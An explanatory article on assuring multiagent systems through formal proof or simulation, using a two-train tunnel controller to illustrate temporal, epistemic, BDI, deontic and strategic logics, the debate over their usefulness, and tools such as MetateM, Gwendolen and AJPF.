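# Provable Design and Simulation in Multiagent Systems

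## What are the two ways to assure the behaviour of a multiagent system?

A multiagent system is a set of programs, called agents, that observe their surroundings, choose their own actions and affect one another. Examples are drones that divide a search area among themselves and programs that trade goods on the internet for different owners. No single program controls the whole system, and interactions between agents can cause a fault even when each agent, taken alone, does what its programmer intended. People who depend on the system therefore want assurance about the behaviour of the whole, for instance that two drones will never collide.

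Designers have two main ways to assure the behaviour of a multiagent system. They can state exactly what property they want, build the agents and the software around them to satisfy it, and prove that it holds. Or they can write a simulation, a model of the system that a computer runs many times, and measure what happens.

### The tunnel and its agents

Researchers have long tested their methods on a small railway. Two trains, one eastbound and one westbound, circle on their own tracks and share a single-track tunnel that has room for only one train. A controller sets a red or green traffic light for each train. Each train signals the controller when it arrives at the tunnel and again when it has left.

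Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2002) describe the controller's rule in *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals*. Both lights start at red. When a train arrives, the controller turns its light green if the other train's light is red. When a train leaves the tunnel, the controller turns its light back to red. Above all, the controller must never let both trains be in the tunnel at once. It should also ensure that a train can always get through but is never forced to enter.

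The programs that drive the trains are agents, and so is the controller. Wooldridge and Ciancarini list four properties of an agent in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*. Autonomy means that it keeps a state other agents cannot access and decides what to do from that state without outside intervention. Reactivity means that it perceives its surroundings and responds in time when they change. Pro-activeness means that it takes the initiative in pursuing goals, and social ability means that it deals with other agents, for example by negotiating or cooperating. The trains have these properties only to a modest degree, but they do have the important freedom to choose whether to enter the tunnel when the light is green. An agent can decline a request, whereas an ordinary software component runs a procedure whenever another component calls it.

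Agents also need a platform, the shared software that runs them, carries their messages and applies rules to them. On the railway, this software carries the trains' signals to the controller. It could also enforce a rule by keeping a train's brakes on while it faces a red light. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based multi-agent systems using discrete event simulation*, distinguish the execution platform from the environment, which handles what the agents perceive and do. On the railway, the environment consists of the tracks, the tunnel and the lights.

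### States, runs and specifications

A state is a snapshot of everything the model tracks. In van der Hoek and Wooldridge's railway, each of the two trains is away, waiting or in the tunnel, and each of the two lights has two possible colours. The trains' positions and the lights' colours alone give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Both trains are in the tunnel in four of these, and the designer must make those four unreachable.

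The number of combinations grows quickly as trains are added. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Męski and Szreter, 2013) describes a version for any number of trains, in which the state of the whole system is again a combination of the agents' local states. Each train has four local states, and the controller has two more states than there are trains. The system therefore has 64 combinations with two trains and about 12.6 million with ten.

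A run is one complete sequence of states that the system passes through. In one run, the eastbound train arrives, gets a green light, enters and leaves before the westbound train arrives. In another, the westbound train arrives first. The trains circle forever, so a run has no last state. Because a train may wait at a green light for any length of time, there are infinitely many runs, even though there are few states.

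The designer writes a specification, which states precisely what the system must always, never or eventually do in these runs. "The two trains are never in the tunnel together" is a specification, but it is too weak by itself, because a controller that kept both lights red forever would satisfy it. *Train Controller*, an example published with the modelling language Rebeca, puts the trains on a bridge and also requires that each train that arrives can eventually pass, whatever the traffic on the other side. No controller could meet both requirements if a train stopped in the tunnel for good, so the designer has to assume that trains eventually leave, and has to write that assumption down.

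The railway is an instance of mutual exclusion, a more general problem that arises whenever several agents need something that only one may have at a time. Wooldridge and Ciancarini specify an agent that hands out such a resource. If someone asks, the agent must eventually give. It must not give unless someone has asked since it last gave, and it must never give to two at once. The specification leaves open how the agent should choose among those who ask, which they consider a virtue because the method should be left to whoever builds the system.

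### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. The controller's rule, as stated in plain English, does not specify what happens if both trains arrive at the same instant while both lights are red. A controller that finishes with one signal before turning to the other will let only one train in, but a controller that checks both lights before changing either will find both red and turn both green. Verifying the system means showing that no run of it turns both lights green.

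Validation means showing that the specification or the model fits the real need and the real world. The model treats a train as a point, either in the tunnel or out of it, but real trains are long. If the locomotive sends the "left" signal as it comes out, the last wagons may still be inside when the other train gets its green light. Even a flawless verification of the model would not reveal this problem.

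In *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, Edmonds and Bryson examine the strategy of agreeing on goals, writing a specification that would meet them, and implementing a system that meets the specification. This strategy succeeds only if the goals are right for the place where the system will finally operate, the specification achieves those goals once the system is in use, and the finished system works as specified. The first two conditions are matters of validation, and only the third is a matter of verification.

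### Proving from the top down

In the top-down strategy, the designer begins with the property. For the railway, that means turning "never both inside" into a formula in one of the logics for time, knowledge and ability. The designer then builds the agents and platform to fit this specification. According to Wooldridge and Ciancarini, the designer can execute the specification directly, have a compiler translate it into a program, or refine it by hand, step by step, until it is simple enough to program. Refining by hand can introduce mistakes, which makes the final step, the proof, even more important.

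A successful proof applies to every run of a model, including the run in which the trains arrive together, however rare that is, and the run in which one train is delayed for a year. It does not cover wagons that the model leaves out.

The strategy suits designers who control the whole system. In *Methodological foundations for agent-based systems*, Fisher, Müller and colleagues (1997) describe building a stand-alone system from scratch as a luxury. They expected that industrial agents would mostly have to work with older software, so much of the effort would go into the interfaces. They thought the case for formal methods was strongest in critical applications such as air traffic control and power stations.

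### Simulating, measuring and revising

The simulation strategy begins with a model of the agents and their surroundings. The designer might give the trains random arrival times and speeds, run the model for 10,000 simulated days, and record how long trains wait and whether two are ever inside together. If the waits are too long, the designer changes the controller's rule, perhaps to favour the train that has waited longest, and runs the model again. *Analysis and synthesis* (Marks, 2012) describes design by simulation as this kind of loop, which continues until the designer is satisfied with the performance. The loop is necessary because the designer can improve performance only by changing rules and structures, and often nobody knows in advance how a change in the rules will affect performance.

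Simulation gives an estimate from some runs of a model. A single bad run refutes the claim that the trains never meet, but a long series of good runs proves it only if, as Marks notes, the possible conditions are so few that the designer can test them all. If the trains arrive at the same instant on one day in a million, 10,000 simulated days have about a 1 per cent chance of including that case. An estimate is therefore of little use without its conditions, and Edmonds and Bryson want programmers to publish the number of runs and the range of settings with each tested claim about their code.

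The quality of the estimate also depends on fidelity, the degree to which the simulation resembles the real system. Baiardi and colleagues warn that a simulator which lumps several of an agent's steps into one event can hide timing faults. A railway simulator that always finished one train's move before beginning the other's would never produce a simultaneous arrival, however many times it ran. A practical advantage of simulation is that the designer can replay a failure. If all chance in the model comes from one random number generator, restarting the generator from the same seed, the number that fixes its sequence, reproduces the run.

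The same model can be used for both strategies. Mocha, the tool that van der Hoek and Wooldridge used, takes a description of the railway and either executes it at random or checks a formula against it. Researchers have long disagreed about how far to rely on each strategy. Fisher and colleagues argued that without principled development engineers "will never know for certain what their system does". Edmonds and Bryson reply, in effect, that for complex systems they will not know in any case, because the intended behaviour is only a hypothesis that needs to be tested by experiment. Still, the two camps partly agree. Fisher and colleagues admit that formal methods do not scale up easily and recommend them for certain critical parts of a system, while Edmonds and Bryson concede that nobody relies on design alone except for toy problems.

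### Simulation for design and simulation for explanation

Many people who simulate agents do not want to build any. Marks describes the difference as one between synthesis and analysis, or design and explanation. An economist may want to explain the weekly price changes of the coffee brands in one supermarket. If simulated brand managers who try to maximise profit produce a similar pattern, the economist has one possible explanation, and must then ask whether quite different assumptions would have produced the pattern too. Engineers worry far less about alternatives, because someone who needs an auction for radio spectrum or a safe controller for a tunnel can use any design that works.

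Validation also differs. To judge an explanation, Marks compares the behaviour a model produces with recorded behaviour. The model is incomplete if it misses something that happened, and inaccurate if it produces something that never did. The designer of an unbuilt railway has no such record. Unrecorded behaviour is not necessarily a defect in the designer's model either, since the purpose may be to see a collision before one occurs.

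The two purposes have led to separate tools. Larsen's *Agent Programming Languages and Logics in Agent-Based Simulation* lists Jason, JACK and GOAL among the platforms for engineering agents, and Mason, Repast and GAMA among those for simulation, which is used to study how a system's overall properties emerge from local interactions. The simulators' agents are typically simpler, so a designer who wants to test real agent software in such a simulator may have to rewrite it first. Baiardi and colleagues object that the designer is then no longer testing the program that will be deployed.

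### Openness and adaptation

So far the railway has been a closed system, with two trains that the designer knew about. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of how agents predict one another, found that nearly all the work it covered assumed closed systems. In an open system, agents can enter or leave while it runs, possibly without telling the others. This is openness in number, as when a third train comes in from a branch line or the westbound train leaves for repair. Jamroga and colleagues add the condition that a newcomer should not force anyone to redesign the rest of the system. They also point out that it matters who the newcomer is, since the railway should take an extra train easily but not necessarily a second controller.

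Openness in kind means that outside developers wrote some of the agents. Wooldridge and Ciancarini stress that designers cannot assume that agents from different organisations share a goal. A freight company's train, for example, might treat a red light as optional when it is running late. Openness in kind and openness in number can each occur without the other. A fixed fleet can contain trains from several firms, and a fleet can grow by adding copies of one program that the designer knows well.

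Adaptation is a change in the agents' behaviour after deployment. A train that learns from experience might discover that it waits less if it sends its arrival signal several kilometres before the tunnel. Edmonds and Bryson see a general trade-off, since an agent that can cope with unforeseen circumstances can usually also behave in ways that nobody expected.

Other authors draw these distinctions slightly differently. Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023), in *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*, distinguish agent, task and type openness. *PLATO* (2026), a paper on systems whose agents and tasks come and go, uses "frame openness" for changes in an agent's goals, preferences or capabilities, which belong under adaptation. Task openness means that tasks appear or disappear during operation, as when the railway has to start carrying night freight, and it can give agents a reason to adapt.

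Both strategies are less reliable when new agents can join the system or existing ones can adapt. A proof covers only the agents in its model, which may not include a newcomer, a stranger's program or an agent that has since learned something new. A simulation samples the behaviour of agents that the modeller knew how to write, so its estimates may no longer apply once different agents arrive or the old ones change.

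## What can specialised logics say about agents?

To prove that the trains never meet, the designer must express that claim as a formula. Ordinary logic can express part of it. Let eastIn mean "the eastbound train is in the tunnel" and westIn mean the same for the westbound train. With the signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), the designer can write ¬(eastIn ∧ westIn). This formula describes a single moment, but the designer needs it to hold at every moment of every run. The designer may also want to express what a train can find out, is trying to do or ought to do, or what the controller can bring about whatever the trains do.

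Logicians handle each of these with extra operators, symbols that turn one formula into another. To define such a logic, they must specify its syntax (the rules for which strings of symbols count as formulas) and its semantics (the rules for when a formula is true in a model).

### Always and eventually

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, trace the use of temporal logic for programs that run without end to a proposal that Pnueli made in 1977. In his linear-time temporal logic, LTL, a formula is true or false at a position in a run. There are four main operators:

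- X φ is true if φ holds in the next state.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ holds now and in every later state.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ holds now or in some later state.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds in every state before that.

The rule for the tunnel is then

G ¬(eastIn ∧ westIn)

and a system satisfies it if every one of its runs does. The requirement that a waiting train should get its turn is

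G (eastWaits → F eastGreen).

The railway does not satisfy this formula, because the westbound train may sit at its green light forever. The assumption that trains eventually move on can be written as G F ¬westGreen, which means that the westbound light is red again and again. This assumption is still not enough, because the westbound train could leave, circle round and get another green light each time before the controller gives one to the waiting train. A main reason to write the requirement as a formula is to find such gaps.

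Since an LTL formula covers all runs, it cannot express that something is merely possible. Computation tree logic, CTL, adds the letters A ("on every run from here") and E ("on some run from here"), which go directly in front of the temporal operators. The tunnel rule becomes AG ¬(eastIn ∧ westIn). *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (2014) has a formula of the same shape for a student database, in which no two students may ever be each other's demonstrator. With E the designer can also write

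AG (eastWaits → EF eastGreen),

which means that a waiting train always has some possible future in which its light turns green. This is true of the railway, provided that the controller comes back to trains it has kept waiting. The stronger formula with AF in place of EF is false, for the reason just given.

### What an agent can tell from its own state

Epistemic logic adds an operator K for each agent and gives "knows" a technical meaning. Two states are indistinguishable for the eastbound train if the train's local state, all the values its program holds, is the same in both. K_east φ is true in a state if φ is true in every state that is indistinguishable from it for the train.

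Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003), in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, applied this definition to the railway and confirmed the formula

AG (eastIn → K_east ¬westIn).

In every reachable state where the eastbound train is in the tunnel, the westbound train is outside it, so the eastbound train knows where the other is not, without observing it. A train outside the tunnel does not know whether the other is inside, because its own position is compatible with either case.

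What a train knows depends on what the modeller includes in its local state. The formulas that van der Hoek and Wooldridge checked refer only to a train's position. If the local state also includes the colour of the train's own light, a train waiting at green does know that the other train is not in the tunnel, because the controller's rule never gives it green while the other is inside.

What an agent knows also depends on what it remembers. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025), an agent knows φ if φ holds after every history that has the same length as the actual one and gives the agent the same observations. Such an agent remembers everything it has seen and how many steps have passed. A train that left the tunnel one step ago would know that the tunnel is still empty, as long as the lights need at least a step to change. A train without memory would not know this,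 because it cannot distinguish having just left from being far away.

K φ → φ is always true on these definitions, since the states that the agent cannot tell apart from the present one include the present one itself. If it is true in every reachable state that the two trains will never meet, then both trains also know this, even without receiving a message that says so. Proving that an agent knows something therefore proves that its state carries the information, but not that its program uses it.

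Other operators describe what groups know. E_Γ φ means that everyone in the group Γ knows φ. C_Γ φ, common knowledge, means that everyone in Γ knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If messages can get lost, no number of messages and acknowledgements will establish common knowledge. For example, a controller that radios "tunnel closed" to a train needs an acknowledgement to know that the message arrived. The train then cannot tell whether its acknowledgement arrived, and the sender of each further message has the same problem.

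### Beliefs, desires and intentions

An agent's information can also be wrong, which K cannot represent. BDI logics replace knowledge with belief, which may be false, and add operators for the agent's desires and intentions. They build on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that people form intentions rather than simply weighing beliefs against desires at every moment. An intention settles a question until there is reason to reopen it.

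In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) set out to specify when an agent may drop a goal. They take belief and goal as basic and use them to define persistent goals, and then intentions. The eastbound train has a persistent goal of getting through the tunnel if it believes that it is not yet through, has the goal of being through later, and will keep this goal at least until it believes either that it is through or that it never will be. An intention is, roughly, a persistent goal to have acted, and to have acted knowingly. Under this definition, a train that intends to pass through the tunnel need not intend the side effects it expects, such as wearing down its brakes.

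*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats belief, desire and intention as equally basic and gives them the operators B, D and I. Each operator has its own set of possible worlds, and each world is a tree of possible futures, as in CTL. B φ is true if φ holds in every world that fits the agent's beliefs, and D and I work the same way for its desires and intentions.

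This machinery allows different degrees of stubbornness. Write p for "the eastbound train has passed the tunnel". A blindly committed train satisfies

I(AF p) → A( I(AF p) U B p ),

meaning that once it intends to pass, it keeps the intention until it believes that it has passed. A single-minded train may also stop when it no longer believes that passing is possible:

I(AF p) → A( I(AF p) U (B p ∨ ¬B(EF p)) ).

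An open-minded train may also give up when it no longer desires to pass, perhaps because the customer has cancelled the freight. If a rockfall blocks the tunnel, the single-minded train gives up when it learns of the rocks, while the blindly committed train keeps waiting. If the tunnel never reopens, the blind formula can be true only through a false belief, because U requires the train to form the belief eventually. The designer of a controller that reserves the tunnel for one train at a time needs to know which kind of train has the reservation.

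Such a formula is harder to interpret when the agent is a program. The modeller can derive K from the program's local state, but has no equally obvious way to find its intention-worlds in the code. In *Decision procedures for BDI logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1998) conceded that it had not been clear how such theories could help build agents. They blamed the lack of a firm semantics and of axioms that prove all and only the valid formulas.

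### Ought, may and the overdraft

Dignum and Sonenberg's *A Dialogical Argument for the Usefulness of Logic in MAS* (multiagent systems) describes how Frank Dignum came to deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, through a practical problem with databases. As a doctoral student, he worked on databases that had to respect constraints, such as a bank's rule that no account may fall below zero. The bank can enforce that rule by refusing withdrawals. But if the bank allows an overdraft of up to $100 and charges monthly interest, a customer who is exactly $100 overdrawn will owe, say, another dollar. If the bank deducts the dollar, the balance falls to −$101, below the limit. If it does not, the interest goes unpaid, and the bank's computer cannot make the customer pay.

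In ordinary logic, the constraint "balance ≥ −100" and the record "balance = −101" contradict each other, and every statement follows from a contradiction. The database systems of the time tested for compliance by checking that facts and constraints were consistent, so one overdrawn customer made the entire database useless, and it halted.

Deontic logic avoids this by dividing states into ideal and non-ideal ones. *Deontic database constraints, violation and recovery* uses this division to define its operators. O φ ("it ought to be that φ") is true if φ holds in all ideal states, and P φ ("φ may be") is true if it holds in at least one. φ is forbidden if O ¬φ is true. Since the present state need not be ideal, O φ and ¬φ can both be true, unlike K φ and ¬φ. The bank can now record O(balance ≥ −100) next to a balance of −$101 without contradiction. The database is then in a non-ideal state,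 and its designer can specify what should happen next, which in Dignum's example is to collect the money from the customer.

The same choice arises at the tunnel. AG (eastRed → ¬eastEnters) means that the train never passes a red light, which is plausible if the platform controls its brakes, whereas AG (eastRed → O ¬eastEnters) means only that it ought not to. The weaker formula is right for trains that outsiders have programmed, and it lets the designer add what the controller ought to do when a train breaks the rule, such as keeping the other light red.

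The new logic had its own problems. Dignum wanted to record which constraint a customer had broken and how often. The label "non-ideal" could record neither, so he needed a separate kind of non-ideal state for each case. Duties that arise from a breach are a worse problem. Wieringa and Meyer, in *Actor-Oriented Specification of Dynamic and Deontic Integrity Constraints*, give the example of a library that should send a reminder if a borrower fails to return a book within three weeks. The obvious formula, O(late → reminder), is automatically true because no book is late in an ideal state. O(late → burnTheLibrary) is true for the same reason. With only O and a set of ideal states, the designer cannot distinguish sensible responses to a breach from absurd ones. Wieringa and Meyer extend the logic with actors who perform the actions and are responsible for the obligations.

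### What a coalition can force

None of these operators expresses who has control. In CTL, AG (out → EG out) means that whenever a train is outside the tunnel, it has some possible future in which it stays outside. The formula does not specify whether the train, the controller or chance would keep it there. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) replaces A and E with the operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, where C is any set of agents, called a coalition. A strategy is a rule that fixes an agent's choice after every possible history. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ is true in a state if the members of C have strategies that ensure φ holds forever, whatever the other agents do. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ work in the same way. A and E are the special cases in which C is empty and in which C contains every agent, respectively.

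Alur and colleagues illustrate the logic with a single train and the controller of a railway gate. Three of their requirements, slightly rewritten, are:

- AG ((out ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G out): the controller can keep out a train that has no permission to enter.
- AG (out → ¬⟨⟨controller⟩⟩F in): the controller cannot force a train to enter.
- AG (out → ⟨⟨controller, train⟩⟩F in): the two together can get the train in.

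On the railway with two trains, the formula ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G ¬(eastIn ∧ westIn) is initially true because the controller could, for example, leave both lights red. It becomes false if the model includes trains that can ignore a red light. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge also asked who can get the westbound train into the tunnel. From any state, all three agents together can do it, and this is common knowledge among them. No smaller coalition can guarantee it, because the eastbound train might already be inside and stay there.

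Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's logic combines ATL with the operator K, so that ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b φ, for example, means "agent a can let b know that φ". But strategies, as in plain ATL, may depend on the whole state, including parts that the agent cannot observe. If the lights fail and the eastbound train cannot see into the tunnel, it still has a strategy for entering when the tunnel is empty and waiting when it is not. Jamroga (2003), in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, identified this as a flaw. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge had seen that the remedy is to require an agent to make the same choice in all states it cannot tell apart, but they had not made this requirement part of the meaning of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩.

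*Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) gives a model in which, under that requirement, one agent alone can ensure that it never collides with another, but the two together cannot ensure that they collide, even if both want to. A collision is possible, but they do not know how to bring one about. A designer therefore needs to know which version of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ a proof uses, because "The controller can keep the trains apart" may mean only that it could do so with information that no sensor reports.

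### The dispute over whether these logics are useful

Bruce Edmonds, who with Bryson also doubts that designers can rely on specifications, attacked this whole style of work at a 2002 workshop on regulated agent-based social systems. The argument that followed led to a special section of the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* two years later. Dignum, Edmonds and Sonenberg (2004) introduced the section in *The Use of Logic in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, and noted that they had also invited criticism of logic, but every paper they ended up with advocated it in some way.

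In *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful for Modelling or Designing*, Edmonds (2002) criticises papers that introduce a new logic and show that it can express a few examples, without any substantial inference or application. He does not object to logic itself. He compares such a paper to one that describes a simulation nobody has run. In his view, being able to express an idea is a poor reason to publish a new logic, because set theory and ordinary predicate logic can already express anything the new logic can. A new logic has to make some task easier, and the only way to show that it does is to use it.

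Edmonds also thinks that these papers tend to choose the wrong logics. Most leave out time, he argues, though it is hard to connect wanting to go for a walk tomorrow with cancelling tomorrow's meeting without mentioning time. They leave out context, though a red light may not forbid a train to enter when a railway worker is waving it through. They leave out numbers, presumably because Gödel showed that no method of proof can capture all the truths of arithmetic. Edmonds thinks this is a bad reason, since nobody will ever prove every truth about a multiagent system anyway. The papers also often lack a formal semantics, which is odd for work on what "believes" or "ought" means.

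Edmonds's charge about time is wrong about Rao and Georgeff's logic, in which each possible world is a tree of possible futures. He also writes that a logic whose models were the possible histories of a multiagent system would be useful, and ATL, which Alur and colleagues had first presented in 1997, comes very close to that description. His charge about numbers is stronger, because no operator in the preceding pages can express "the average wait is under four minutes". Some later logics do include clocks in their formulas. *Logic Column 19* (2007) describes a level crossing where the controller sends the order to lower the gate exactly 100 milliseconds after a train signals its approach. One of its formulas combines time limits with knowledge, and is about whether the train must allow for the possibility that the gate has not responded within 50 milliseconds. Such formulas are still far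 from expressing averages, let alone context.

Dignum and Sonenberg reply mostly with cases, such as the overdraft. Dignum grants that predicate logic could have expressed it, but he would not have got from it the ideas of a violation and an ideal state, which solved the problem. In another case, auditors had rules for paper-based deals, and nobody was sure which rules still mattered once computers did the trading. Analysing the rules in a logic with a knowledge operator revealed a principle behind them, that both parties should know equally well how far the deal has got and be unable to deny it later. One could then check whether any electronic procedure served that purpose. Even the paradoxes of deontic logic were useful to Dignum, because he learned from them where to expect trouble, for instance in balancing social rules against an agent's autonomy.

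Dignum and Sonenberg's most concrete claim is that the logics led to programming languages. BDI logic was too limited for anyone to build agents from it alone, which prompted KARO, a framework that describes agents by their knowledge, abilities and opportunities and is based on a logic of actions and their results. KARO became the basis of 3APL, a working language for programming agents. Dignum and Sonenberg admit that all this concerns single agents, and that logics for whole societies of agents have yet to go through the same development.

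In *Comments on "A Dialogical Argument for the Usefulness of Logic in MAS"*, Edmonds accepts more of this than one might expect, since Dignum applies logic to real problems, as Edmonds had long asked. But he does not accept the flattering history of BDI, arguing that nobody had shown the properties of the logic to be pivotal to languages such as dMARS, an early attempt to implement it. Programmers used the logic as a loose analogy, and many researchers wrote papers that only looked as if they were about BDI agents.

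*Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003), a survey from the same period, describes six languages in which a computer can execute a logical specification directly. It also reports that most executable languages of this kind are inefficient, scale badly and suit only simple prototypes, although even a prototype can expose a mistake in the specification early. The survey supports Dignum and Sonenberg's claim that the logics were fruitful, but it does not show that agents programmed in this way work better than others, which is the sort of evidence Edmonds wanted.

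By the end, the parties agree that abstraction and formal models can greatly help in building multiagent systems, that the choice of a logic is a practical one, and that no set of simple principles will cover every kind of system. Dignum and Sonenberg even grant that logic seems premature for social scientists who simulate large populations of learning agents. But they point out that people who run simulations often cannot tell whether a result is interesting or merely follows from how they set up the model, and they propose the slogan "No experimentation without explanation". Edmonds accepts the slogan and adds the converse, that nobody should publish an explanation without an experiment.

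They disagree about that addition. Dignum and Sonenberg hold that working out the concepts can be progress in itself, and that waiting for an implementation may hold a field back for years. Edmonds thinks theory does damage when it gets too far ahead of its evidence, as when Aristotle's mistaken anatomy helped to delay the spread of knowledge gained from dissection. He says the two sides differ over whether empty papers are harmless background noise or an active, preventable harm, and he doubts that anyone will ever settle the question. He is probably right, because neither side offers a way to measure how much time a bad formalism wastes or a good one saves.

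*Formal Systems ∧ Agent-Based Social Simulation = ⊥?* (Fasli, 2004), where ⊥ stands for a contradiction, proposes that the designer write the rules of an artificial society in logic and use them as the specification for a simulation. If the runs show that the rules have bad effects, the designer amends the formulas and runs the simulation again. At the tunnel, the rule might be that a train which passes a red light loses its next turn. A simulation might show that one offence can delay every train for the rest of the day, which the formula alone would not reveal. Fasli describes this as verifying the formal model, but in the terms used for the railway it is closer to validation, because it checks whether the rules are the right ones to have.

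Fasli's example shows why she wants the help. John, a doctoral student, must give his supervisor a paper by Monday and play for his football team on Sunday. Fasli has operators for his obligations, for the sanctions that each side has a right to impose, and for his preference between the obligations. But she describes the event that starts the conflict, the supervisor's request on Friday morning, only in English. Her language contains "always" and "until", but her formulas only constrain what may happen, and without a model of how one state leads to the next they amount to what she calls a snapshot. She admits that Edmonds's criteria would have led to her paper's rejection. She also names questions that she does not expect to answer with axioms, such as when and why agents join forces, and looks to simulation for those.

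## How are agents proved to meet a specification?

A formula such as G ¬(eastIn ∧ westIn) describes what the railway must do, but the designer still needs programs that do it. The designer can run the formula itself as a program, refine it step by step until it is detailed enough to be code, or write the code separately and check it against the formula. *Modular Multi-Agent Design*, by Fisher, Dennis and Hepple, describes these three routes, all of which require the specification to be satisfiable, meaning that at least one possible run makes it true. A specification that requires both lights to stay red forever and every train to get through is not satisfiable, so no controller can meet it.

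### Running the specification as a program

MetateM is a programming language whose programs are temporal formulas. As Fisher (2006), in *METATEM*, explains, the computer first translates the programmer's formulas into rules of three kinds. They constrain the first state, the next state, or some state in the future. A controller for the tunnel might contain one of each:

start → ¬westGreen

eastIn → X ¬westGreen

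westArrives → F westGreen

The computer then builds a run, one state at a time. It chooses a first state that fits the "start" rules. In each state it checks which other rules apply. Those with X limit the choices for the next state, and those with F add a goal to a list. The computer picks a next state that respects the limits and achieves as many of the listed goals as possible, trying the oldest first. If the westbound train arrives while the eastbound train is inside, westGreen goes on the list and stays there because the second rule blocks it. Once the eastbound train is out, the westbound light can turn green.

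Some choices lead to a dead end, where either no next state is consistent with the rules, or a goal has been unmet for too long. The computer then goes back to an earlier choice and tries another. For formulas without variables, this procedure produces a satisfying run if and only if one exists. A single agent of this kind needs no separate proof, because its program is its specification.

The guarantee is weaker with several agents. In Concurrent MetateM, each agent runs its own formulas and broadcasts a message when it makes certain propositions true. Once it has sent a message, it cannot undo the choices it made before sending it. Suppose both trains arrive together, the controller gives the eastbound train a green light, and that train breaks down permanently in the tunnel, so westGreen can never become true. The controller ought to undo its choice and let the westbound train go first,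 but the eastbound train has already acted on its green light. Directly executed agents can therefore reach states from which they cannot satisfy their formulas. Researchers have developed rules of thumb for avoiding such states, but no method that guarantees agents will avoid them.

The order of the goals matters too. Fisher imagines an agent that wants to be famous, to sleep, to eat lunch and to make lunch, with fame as the oldest goal. Working through the goals from oldest to newest would be foolish, since the agent has no idea how to become famous and cannot eat lunch before making it. *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework* lets the programmer supply a function that reorders the list before each step. The original guarantee then holds only if the reordering is fair, meaning that no goal waits forever. For example, a controller that always moved express trains to the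 front could leave a freight train at a red light indefinitely.

### Refining the specification into code

In the second route, the designer starts with specification A, writes a more detailed specification B, and proves B → A. A then allows every run that B allows, so anything that follows from A also follows from B. For the tunnel, A might require only that the lights are never both green and that every arriving train eventually gets a green light. B might add that the controller keeps a queue and serves the trains in order of arrival. A further step could specify how the controller stores the queue, and it would need its own proof.

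A step can also divide one agent into several. Fisher and colleagues give a pattern for requirements of the form "if this happens, that eventually follows". On the railway, the pattern could divide the work among a sensor, a controller and a signal:

arrives → F report

report → F order

order → F green

If all three always hold, then arrives → F green always holds too. The proof is the same whatever the propositions mean, so a designer can reuse it as a template. But it leaves out the messages between the agents. The designer has to add the assumption G (send → F receive), meaning that every message sent is eventually received, and the platform has to make this true.

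Refinement proofs become difficult when the specification mixes time with beliefs, goals and probabilities. Fisher and colleagues knew of no procedure that could automatically generate code from such specifications. The designer must also use refinement from the beginning. If another company has already written the train's software, no chain of proofs links it to the specification, and the only option is to examine the finished program.

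### Programming with beliefs, goals and plans

Finished programs are easier to examine if their language has explicit beliefs and goals. A BDI agent has a store of beliefs, a set of goals and a library of plans. Gwendolen is a BDI language designed for verification. Each of its plans has a trigger, a guard (the conditions under which the plan applies) and a body (the steps to take). A much simplified program for the eastbound train might have two plans:

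- Goal "through", no belief "green": tell the controller "arrived", then wait for the belief "green".
- Goal "through", belief "green": enter the tunnel, then wait for the belief "through".

A Gwendolen agent executes its plans by repeating a fixed reasoning cycle, which Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, describe as follows:

1. The agent collects perceptions and messages, turns them into beliefs, and forms intentions in response to new beliefs.
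2. It selects an intention, by default the first in a queue.
3. If the intention has no plan yet, the agent looks for plans whose trigger and guard fit, and by default takes the first one in the program.
4. It carries out one step of the plan, such as sending a message, acting, changing a belief or adopting a further goal.
5. It puts the intention at the back of the queue and starts again.

At first the train does not believe its light is green, so it follows the first plan, which is to report its arrival and wait. When the light changes, perception adds the belief "green" and the first plan ends. The train still does not believe it is through, so it keeps the goal and looks for a plan again. The guard of the second plan is now true, so the train enters.

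### How AJPF explores every branch

Even this small program has many possible runs, because the light may change early, late or never, and other agents may act between any two of the train's steps. Testing covers some of these runs. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) presents AJPF, a tool that covers all of them if the number of states is finite and the computer has enough time and memory.

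The interpreter that executes the agent's plans is a Java program, which AJPF runs on a special virtual machine that can save a state and return to it later. When more than one next step is possible, for instance because either of two agents could move first, AJPF picks one and follows it until the run ends or reaches a state that the search has already visited. It then returns to the most recent choice that still has an untried option, and repeats this until it has explored every branch. During the search, AJPF checks the states against the formula, and any run that violates the formula is a counterexample that the programmer can study.

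The search depends on recognising states it has already visited. If the interpreter kept a running count of its steps, no two states would be identical and the search would not end. Dennis and colleagues therefore exclude such counters when comparing states. They also save time by checking the formula only at the end of each reasoning cycle.

In AJPF, an agent believes whatever follows from the contents of its belief store, and intends something if it has that goal and has selected a plan for it. The tool can look both up in the program's memory, whereas the possible worlds of the BDI logics have no obvious counterpart in a program. AJPF's logic is simpler than the BDI logics, though, and has no formulas about what one agent believes that another believes.

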